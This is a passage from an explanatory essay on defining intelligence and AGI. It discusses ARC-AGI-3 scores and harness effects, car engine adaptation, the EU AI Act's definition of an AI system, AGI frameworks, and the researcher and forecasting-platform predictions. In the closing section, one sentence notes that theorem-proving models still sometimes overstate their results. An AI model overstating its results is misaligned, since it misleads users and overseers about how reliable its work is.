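The last row means that people can solve all the games, not that an average person would score 100%. The contest results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the previous year's winner had scored only 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's result came from puzzles in a hidden test set and earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

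GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

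Constantin (2026) reports on the gap between the two scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The title gives the harness too much credit, because the harness preserves reasoning that the model has to produce. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a notepad would also do badly. If their memory returned and they won the game, we wouldn't say that the memory had won it. The gap does show how much these games depend on building up knowledge from one move to the next.

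ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact descriptions, with logical rules for how each game worked and its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It then used these descriptions to plan its moves. A model-based diagnoser also reasons from a description of how things work, but engineers have to write it. Astra wrote its own by trying things out, like the robot that worked out its own shape.

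The results are harder to interpret as a measure of efficiency. ARC Prize's launch-day report stated that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, though Constantin notes that the foundation revised five of its figures after launch. Whatever the exact figure, it counts only experience within the game, and Astra had already trained on far more material than any person could read in a lifetime. A hidden test set prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but not from practising on similar games. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that a model can master an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person overall. Whether it also shows that a model has AGI depends on the definition of AGI, which matters a great deal in forecasting.

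### What a car learns about its fuel

Morton put "learning" in quotation marks in describing how an engine computer adapts. His best example is probably adaptive fuel correction. Gasoline burns completely with about 14.7 times its weight in air, so the computer estimates how much air is entering the engine and looks up the stored amount of fuel to add. A partly blocked injector, a weak fuel pump or a small air leak will make that amount wrong. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust shows whether the engine got too much or too little fuel, and the computer corrects the amount immediately.

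If the computer keeps making the same correction, it gradually adds that correction to a stored number. Suppose that an air leak means the engine needs 8% more fuel, and that each update adds a quarter of the correction that the stored number does not yet cover. The stored number rises from 0 to 2%, then to 3.5%, and after ten updates it is about 7.5%. The computer keeps this number when the driver switches off the engine, so the next trip begins with nearly the right mixture. Real systems usually keep several such numbers, for different speeds and loads.

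Engineers also limit the stored number, often to around 25% in either direction. If a large leak requires a 35% correction, the number stops at the limit and the computer stores a fault code, such as P0171 for too little fuel. The computer therefore uses the same number to compensate for small faults and to help diagnose large ones.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, this raises the controller's score slightly because it brings success in more environments, whether or not it counts as learning. In the first version of the toy example, we could replace the engine environment with two, a new engine and a worn one, each with a complexity of 5 bits. A controller with no fuel correction might earn 0.95 with the new engine but 0.5 with the worn one, for a score of 0.045. If the correction raises its reward with the worn engine to 0.9, the score becomes 0.058, still below the generalist's 0.338.

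Wang's definition gives a more mixed result. The correction is a simple form of adaptation, because it happens within the lifetime of one car, depends on that car's experience, and uses the past to predict the future. But the car's knowledge is sufficient in Wang's sense, since engineers supplied a complete procedure for finding the right number. The number changes so that the car's ability to keep the mixture correct stays the same. Wang could probably count this as no more than a trace of intelligence.

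The car needs only a few minutes of driving to find the right correction, but this shows little intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the car learns quickly thanks to its priors. Engineers had already decided what to measure, which number to change, in which direction, and how far, so the car had only to fill in a value. If the stored number moves in steps of 1% between −25% and +25%, it has 51 possible values, so the car learns at most log₂51, or about 5.7 bits. The car also has almost nothing to generalize, because the next trip is so similar to the last.

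The definitions treat the four test systems as follows, with fuel correction added for comparison:

| System | Success in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | very little | none | none |
| Fault monitor | very little | none: its limits are fixed | none: engineers supplied its skill |
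| Fuel correction | slightly more than without it | a trace | almost none: it fills in a value |
| Model-based diagnoser | some: it works on any device that engineers can describe to it | little: it chooses what to measure next, but does not improve with experience | little: a new device requires a new description from engineers |
| General-purpose AI model | a great deal | a good deal within a task, but it may not last | a good deal in new games, after enormous training |

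The AI model can adapt during use, even though the numbers inside such a model usually stay fixed once training ends. In ARC-AGI-3, it works out the rules of a game while playing and uses what it has found to choose its next moves. These findings are kept in the record of the game and are lost when the game ends, unless the surrounding software saves them. A car's fuel correction, by contrast, may last for months.

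It seems fair to drop Morton's quotation marks, because the car keeps something from its experience and performs better as a result, which is what people ordinarily mean by learning. Training a neural network also consists of adjusting stored numbers by a fixed rule, so the fact that the car only adjusts a stored number this way is no reason to deny that it learns. The difference is in what the numbers can come to represent. The car's number can only mean "how much extra fuel", because engineers fixed its meaning in advance. Training can make the numbers in a large network represent grammar, chess or how air leaks affect engines, without anyone having decided what most of them would mean. If a mechanic replaces the leaking hose, the car's stored 8% becomes a mistake, which the same rule slowly corrects without the car ever having any information about hoses.

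## Where the law separates AI from ordinary software

A regulator has to decide which products a law covers, even if researchers never agree on how much breadth or learning intelligence requires. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI systems and imposes duties on others. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, fines can reach 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. A manufacturer may therefore need to know whether the software that diagnoses faults in its products is an AI system under the Act.

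### Seven elements

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system without using the word "intelligent". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. A car's misfire monitor easily meets most of them:

| Element of the definition | Does a misfire monitor meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is machine-based | yes |
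| Its designers meant it to work with some autonomy | yes: it runs without anyone's help |
| It may adapt after deployment | it doesn't adapt, but it doesn't have to |
| It has explicit or implicit objectives | yes: catching misfires is implicit in its rules |
| It infers from its input how to generate outputs | probably not |
| Its outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | yes: it decides whether to store a code |
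| Its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment | yes: it switches on a light |

A simple thermostat with a chip would get the same answers. The autonomy requirement excludes very little, because the Commission rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Whether ordinary control software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "infers".

The EU took most of this wording from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* compares its current definition with the 2019 version, which covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. A thermostat arguably met that definition, since it decides when to heat a room to the temperature its owner chose. The current definition, which member countries approved in November 2023 (OECD, 2024), requires a system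 to infer how to generate its outputs. It also no longer requires people to define the objectives. For example, a language model learns to imitate human text, and its engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in that text.

The definition requires a system to infer *how* to generate outputs, and both the OECD and the Commission take this to include inference while people are building the system. For example, training a neural network on recordings of engines produces a method for getting from sensor readings to a diagnosis, without an engineer having to write it down. Engineers often use "inference" differently, for the step from an input to an output, and in that sense a thermostat might infer from a cold room that it should turn on the heat.

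Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive but does not have to be. This is practical because general-purpose AI models usually stay fixed after training, so a law that required learning after deployment could miss many of the most capable systems. Adaptiveness alone is also not enough to make a system AI. A car's fuel correction adapts, but only by a procedure that engineers wrote out in full.

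The OECD considers adaptiveness important mainly because it makes safety harder to guarantee. A test of a fixed system remains valid as long as the system and its use stay the same. If the system keeps learning, regulators need assurances about every version it might become, whatever data it receives.

### What counts as inferring

Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, partly clarifies "infers". It distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission published guidelines explaining this in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

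The Commission recognizes two families of techniques that allow a system to infer:

- **Machine learning.** The system learns from data. A spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled, while a robot arm can learn to grasp objects by trial and error.
- **Logic- and knowledge-based methods.** Experts encode facts, rules and relationships, and the system draws conclusions from them. The Commission's examples include deductive engines and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, a description that fits MYCIN.

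It then excludes four groups of systems because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output:

- **Aids to mathematical optimization**, which speed up or approximate established methods. One example is a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth.
- **Basic data processing**, which follows fixed instructions, as when a database lists everyone who bought a certain product last month.
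- **Classical heuristics**, which use experience-based methods to find approximate solutions. The example is a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data.
- **Simple prediction**, where a basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's is in this group.

The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to give a complete list of what is in or out.

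### Three diagnosers and one warning light

Suppose the coolant temperature sensors in three cars stick at −40 °C on a mild day, after the engines have been running for twenty minutes. Each car has a different diagnostic program, and all three programs turn on the same warning light. No court or regulator has ruled on these programs, but the Commission's text suggests how the law would classify them.

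The program in one car stores a code if the reading is below a fixed limit of −30 °C when the engine is warm. It is probably not an AI system, because this looks like basic data processing, which the Commission describes as following "fixed human-programmed rules" without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life.

The phrase "at any stage" complicates this distinction. Engineers might choose the limit of −30 °C themselves, or they might derive it by training on thousands of labelled recordings. Cars built either way would make exactly the same comparison, but only the second method would involve machine learning. The exclusion for simple prediction would probably keep the trained version outside the law too, since a basic statistical rule could find such a limit. Still, an inspector could not determine whether the law applies just by reading the code in the car.

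Another car has a model-based diagnoser. Its model of the cooling system describes how coolant warms up and what a working sensor should report. No fault in the pump or the radiator could make the coolant as cold as the sensor reports on a mild day, so the program concludes that the sensor is broken. This method closely matches the Commission's account of logic- and knowledge-based methods, so the program is probably an AI system.

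A manufacturer could dispute this by pointing out that people wrote the whole description. The OECD partly agrees. It considers the knowledge engineer who builds such a system by hand "the source of part of the intelligence", but adds that the system may contribute complex reasoning of its own. It gives the example of Deep Blue, whose engineers supplied the rules of chess. Those rules were enough for legal moves but not for good ones, which came largely from the machine's reasoning about how the game might continue.

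Deep Blue is an awkward example for the Commission because the chess program it excludes from its definition of AI also looks ahead and scores positions. If that program only applies predefined rules, perhaps the diagnoser does too. The best reply is that the Commission describes heuristics as ways of finding approximate solutions when exact ones are impractical, whereas a diagnoser of the kind Reiter described deduces exactly which sets of broken parts are consistent with the readings. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, which supports counting the diagnoser as AI but makes the exclusion of the chess program harder to understand.

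The program in the remaining car is an autoencoder trained on healthy engines. It cannot reconstruct this combination of readings well, so it reports an anomaly. The Commission lists anomaly detection under unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and autoencoders under self-supervised learning. This program is probably an AI system too, unless a much simpler rule would have performed equally well.

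The driver cannot tell the programs apart by looking at the light. The law mostly follows Block's principle that how a system produces its behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. This is defensible for a safety law, because an inspector can check a fixed limit by reading it but needs other methods to check a trained network.

### Age and performance as tests

In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the Commission concedes that some optimization systems can infer, but argues that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that one sign of this is that people have used a system in an established way "for many years". The guidance thus comes close to adopting the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes familiar.

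How long a system has been in use is weak evidence of how it works. Expert systems for medical diagnosis date from the 1970s, before California's first rules on self-diagnosis in cars, yet the Commission counts them as AI. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand, which could explain favouring old methods. That would be a reason to regulate old methods more lightly, but not to deny that they infer.

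The exclusion for simple prediction is stranger. In paragraph 49, the Commission accepts that such systems may use machine learning but excludes them from the definition because of their performance. Suppose that engineers train an autoencoder to find faults, then discover that a rule flagging any reading far from the average finds just as many, with no more false alarms. The autoencoder would apparently not be an AI system until they improved it enough to outperform the rule. A manufacturer could not know whether its product was an AI system without building a simpler detector for comparison, and the guidelines don't specify how much better the product has to perform. Two detectors with the same error rate can also fail on different cars, so they may not pose the same risk.

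The Commission counts expert systems as AI in paragraph 39 of its guidelines, but in paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules or on historical or scientific data. The two passages are compatible if only some expert systems are AI. But the guidelines do not explain how to tell which ones are, and both kinds use rules that people wrote.

Data Protection Report traces this difficulty to recital 12, which excludes rules defined solely by people but includes knowledge-based systems, whose rules people also define. In its reading of the February version, the Commission seems to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, whoever wrote them. In a car, one rule for spotting a loose fuel cap looks like ordinary software, while five hundred such rules, with a program that combines them to reach a conclusion, look like an expert system.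 The guidelines don't specify where one becomes the other.

*What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the requirement to "infer how to generate outputs" remains vague and ambiguous when people apply it to real examples. The model-based diagnoser shows the difficulty. In paragraph 29, the Commission writes that this phrase should be understood as referring to the building phase. But people do most of the work of building a model-based diagnoser, and the program reasons later, in the car. It counts as AI only because the Commission elsewhere accepts reasoning from encoded knowledge as a form of inference.

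### The Irish objections

As soon as the guidelines appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organization, raised three objections in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

The most important disagreement in practice is about logistic regression, one of the most common methods in the industry. It is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The Commission mentions it among the long-established methods in its exclusion for optimization. ICCL argues that this exclusion applies only to improving computations, so the Act covers logistic regression when an agency uses it to help decide who is eligible for public assistance. Data Protection Report, by contrast, described the same passage as potentially good news for banks and insurers, which often use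 regression to assess credit risk and price policies.

ICCL also found that the guidelines contradict the Act. According to recital 12, AI goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL takes the "or" to mean that any one of these is enough, so the Commission cannot consistently hold that a system infers but does only basic data processing. ICCL called the argument from long use "bizarre" and objected to the exclusion based on performance, but the Commission kept both passages when it formally adopted the guidelines in July.

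### Why a washing machine may escape anyway

The Commission has a partial defence. It points out at the end of the guidelines that the Act will impose no duties for the "vast majority" of systems, even if they qualify as AI. The Act's rules mainly cover banned practices, high-risk systems and a few cases in which companies must disclose their use of AI. If a washing machine's manufacturer has no duties for its software either way, it hardly matters whether that software is an AI system.

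Software can be high-risk if certain EU safety laws cover a product and require an outside body to assess it. The software must be either a safety component of that product or the product itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, list detecting worn parts as a possible safety function if the failure of those parts could hurt someone. An AI system that monitors brake wear therefore has a safety function, while one that monitors the clarity of washing water does not.

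The European Commission expects most AI in thermostats and washing machines to fall outside the high-risk category, because a failure would usually cause only discomfort or inconvenience. But an AI system that adjusts combustion in a gas boiler to save fuel could be a safety component, even though it has no safety function, if its failure might cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. As the Commission repeats in the general part of the draft, software can be classified as high-risk only if it first meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).

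EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change that definition, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They did clarify the term "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Being part of a regulated product is not enough. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component, whatever its provider intended.

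The amendments also postponed the rules. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to a group of products that includes cars and aircraft, so most requirements for AI in cars would have to come through vehicle legislation.

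The Commission's defence works well for household appliances, where a wrong classification does little harm. It works badly for ICCL's example, because deciding who receives public assistance is a high-risk use, and a person's legal protection may depend on whether logistic regression counts as inference. The definition matters more for this kind of software, which few people would call intelligent, than for the products that people casually describe that way.

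Except in obvious cases such as word processors, Data Protection Report therefore advises companies to ask first whether a use would be banned or high-risk, and only then whether the software is an AI system. For most self-diagnosing products, the answer to the first question will make the second unnecessary.

### The courts and California

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the definition yet. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two references from national courts as the earliest to invoke the Act's substantive provisions, but both are about Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions. In a more relevant case, reported in MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), judges have asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. Such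 software might work out the consequences of known physical laws without having learned anything, which would make it a useful test of how far inference extends. But the court could avoid that issue by finding that the use is not high-risk.

California adopted a similar definition in 2024 for several of its laws. Under Assembly Bill 2885, artificial intelligence is an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition doesn't mention adaptiveness, even as an option, and it has no counterpart to recital 12 that expressly excludes rules written by people. The model-based diagnoser and the autoencoder would probably qualify there too. The fixed limit probably would not, but a lawyer would have to argue this from the ordinary meaning of "infer", which is vague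 enough for someone to claim that a program infers a broken sensor from a reading of −40 °C.

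## How the definition changes a forecast

A forecast of when machine intelligence will arrive means nothing until someone names the event that would count as its arrival. If that event is a machine adjusting its behavior to its sensor readings, it happened in the nineteenth century with the thermostat. If it is a machine finding combinations of faults that nobody had listed, it had happened by 1987. Legg and Hutter's formula gives no date, because it produces a score but sets no threshold for intelligence.

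Most forecasts are now about AGI, which people define in very different ways. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists some of the definitions. One requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people. Another, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, requires intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. A machine could meet Marcus's definition years before it met the other, so two people could give different dates for AGI even if they expected the same machines.

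### Levels, scores and jobs

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds for the higher levels:

- **Competent:** the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- **Expert:** the 90th percentile
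- **Virtuoso:** the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than every human

Below these levels are Emerging and Level 0, which covers software that isn't AI. A narrow system has to reach the threshold only on its own task, while a general one has to reach it on most tasks. According to a workshop discussion in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), Competent AGI is closest to what most people mean by "AGI".

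The word "most" matters as much as the percentiles. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on three tasks out of ten, the 92nd on three, the 60th on two and the 20th on two. If "most" means more than half, the model is Expert AGI, because it passes the 90th percentile on six tasks. If "most" means at least 80%, the model is only Competent, and if it means at least 90%, the model falls short of Competent.

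Another limit of the grid is that it compares machines with people at a task but doesn't measure how difficult the task is. A car's misfire monitor detects differences of a fraction of a millisecond in the crankshaft's timing, which no mechanic could do. If the monitor counts as AI at all, it is therefore Superhuman at its narrow task, a level above AlphaGo, the Go program that Morris and colleagues rate as Virtuoso.

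Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that AI systems from about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI on this grid. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the same framework's result differently, as competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. Both descriptions may fit the same systems, since a model could be competent at a few tasks and only emerging at the rest. But anyone who counts Emerging AGI as AGI has to say that AGI had arrived by 2024.

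*Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five degrees of generality, that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general. Google DeepMind published a follow-up in May, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The lack of comparisons is a serious problem for a grid based on percentiles, because placing a model at the 90th percentile of skilled adults requires testing skilled adults.

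*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from intelligence tests. They divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
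|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The score for each ability is capped, so a model cannot make up for a weakness in one by excelling at another. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject. A model that stores no long-term memories cannot score above 90% overall.

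A straight-line forecast from these two totals does not reflect what may be the hardest part, since the score for storing memories did not rise at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. The totals also depend on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored 44%.

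Other definitions are based on the work AI can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A more specific version appears in the title of a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which quotes a forecast of a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2027.

Definitions of this kind have to specify which year's jobs they mean. Most people once worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work, but nobody thinks farm machinery is AGI. If AI takes over 90% of the knowledge work of 2026, people will probably move to other work, and the AI might then do much less than 90% of the jobs that exist. A forecaster who means the jobs of 2026 will give an earlier date for AGI than one who means the jobs people have at the time.

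### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence that wording moves dates comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about human-level AI in two ways:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
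- **Full automation of labor** arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

They then combined the individual answers into one forecast for each question. These are the dates from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
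| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart. By comparison, the date for every task moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The gap is hard to justify. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it could arrive earlier, since some tasks belong to no one's job. The groups' combined forecasts are therefore inconsistent, though no individual had to hold contradictory views, because separate groups answered the two questions. The question about tasks went to 1,714 people and the one about occupations to 774.

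*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the later date for full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but survey respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Some may have considered adoption anyway.

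Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest it may be a framing effect, in which the way a question is asked changes the answers, and they point out that the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about an especially hard job to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

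In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether the researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for several generations. They probably don't, and it seems more likely that many of them had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of.

The gap also predates the current generation of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 45 years and every occupation within 122. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, said the questions got very different answers in the 2023 round, "as always".

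The dates are now mostly of historical interest. The project has since published its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, and the title indicates that the forecast dates moved earlier. Even those answers came before AI models began settling famous mathematical conjectures.

### Two AGI questions on one website

Questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus need resolution criteria, the rules for deciding when an event has happened. A user named Anthony (2020) opened a question about the first "weakly general" AI system. Seven months later, Barnett (2020) opened one with stricter rules, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. Manifold, another platform, has a copy with the same title and the same requirement.

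| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Prize | a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Tests | SAT mathematics and sentences with ambiguous pronouns | difficult questions in many subjects, and programming problems |
| Practical task | learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | assemble a model car, using a robot |
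| Median forecast in October 2025 | August 2027 | 2033 |
| Median forecast in mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

About 1,800 people have forecast on the weaker question and 1,900 on the stricter one. In mid-2026 the median forecasts for the two questions were a little over three years apart. Metaculus's uncertainty range for the stricter question alone was much wider than that gap, running from March 2028 to October 2036.

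The median dates also moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and mid-2026. General AI came nearly three years closer, while weakly general AI slipped by about three weeks. Progress is unlikely to have delayed the easier achievement, so forecasters were more plausibly waiting for someone to satisfy the exact rules. Current models easily solve SAT mathematics, but a single system has to meet every condition, and the organizers of the Loebner Prize no longer hold the contest. The forecast for weakly general AI therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run an old test.

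Metaculus requires a system to assemble a model car, while Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities make a system more general but don't require them. A model that outperformed most skilled adults at every kind of mental work, but couldn't control a robot well enough to fit a wheel, would be AGI on their grid but not on Metaculus. Others worry that even the stricter question is too easy. In Manifold's prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the person who asked the question not being comfortable calling a system that met its criteria AGI. The market has too few traders for the figure to mean much, but it illustrates how someone can write detailed rules for a word and still doubt that they capture its meaning.

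### Being wrong about progress

Chalmers's method of elimination also applies to forecasts. If two people stop using "AGI" and instead forecast a particular test score, any remaining disagreement is about progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, to be 32% by the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 97% for 2030. The 32% forecast was too low however intelligence is defined, and Todd doesn't use a definition to defend it.

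Other forecasts that he examined were also too low:

| Target for the end of 2026 | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

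Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so not every prediction about AI should have been bolder.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose that a score doubles every four months, starting at 2%. After 20 months it has doubled five times and reached 64%. Someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every four months would have predicted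 12%. (The doubling has to stop before 100%, so this pattern can't continue for long.)

Forecasters don't always underestimate progress on a sharply defined target. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in another survey was 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Even these targets need some care. Epoch AI later had to correct the result for a test of computer use from 66.3% to 72.6%, though people can find and fix mistakes of that kind.

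The researchers in the 2024 survey made the largest forecasting error that Todd's article describes. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. That gap is much smaller than the 69 years between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation", but the mathematical problem did not change after the forecast, so the researchers were wrong about how soon AI would solve it.

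People can also disagree about progress even when they answer the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. "Nobel-level" is a little vague, but probably not vague enough to explain a gap that large. The staff may know more about what is coming, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work at an AI company. The figures alone cannot separate these explanations.

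Another result from the survey is less clear. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. Both groups answered the same question, but a programmer and a nurse are forecasting the automation of different jobs. The two groups could therefore give different answers even if they agreed completely about future AI.

A forecaster can choose an event that matters more than a test score but may be harder to observe. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher". This would arrive roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In November all of them predicted that this would probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress much. Previously, the most bullish of them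 had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. He changed his mind because of new evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research, not because of a new definition. But no company will ever face exactly this choice, so people may still disagree about when the event took place.

### Whether AGI already exists

The dispute about whether AGI has already arrived has continued through 2026 because the two sides have different requirements for AGI. It should be easier to settle than a forecast, since people can test the machines.

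Those who say yes emphasize breadth. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Bubeck and colleagues made the central claim in 2023, that large language models have a form of general intelligence. On this view, good performance on a wide range of tasks is enough, because no person is good at everything either. The case has become much stronger since then, as models have mastered unfamiliar games and proved famous theorems.

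Those who say no have several criteria:

- **A complete set of abilities.** Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match a well-educated adult in all ten areas, and GPT-5 did not.
- **Efficient learning.** Skill alone is not enough for Chollet, who looks at how efficiently a system learns.
- **Reliability.** Marcus requires a machine to be about as dependable as a person, and models that can prove theorems still sometimes overstate their results.

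*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tests a strong version of the claim that AGI exists, using the well-educated adult as the standard. The claim fails because a machine would need to match such a person across the full range of abilities, and the systems considered, from 2024 and 2025, were excellent in some areas but very weak in others, especially storing long-term memories. Given the age of those systems, the result is better evidence of how the standard works than of what the latest models can do.

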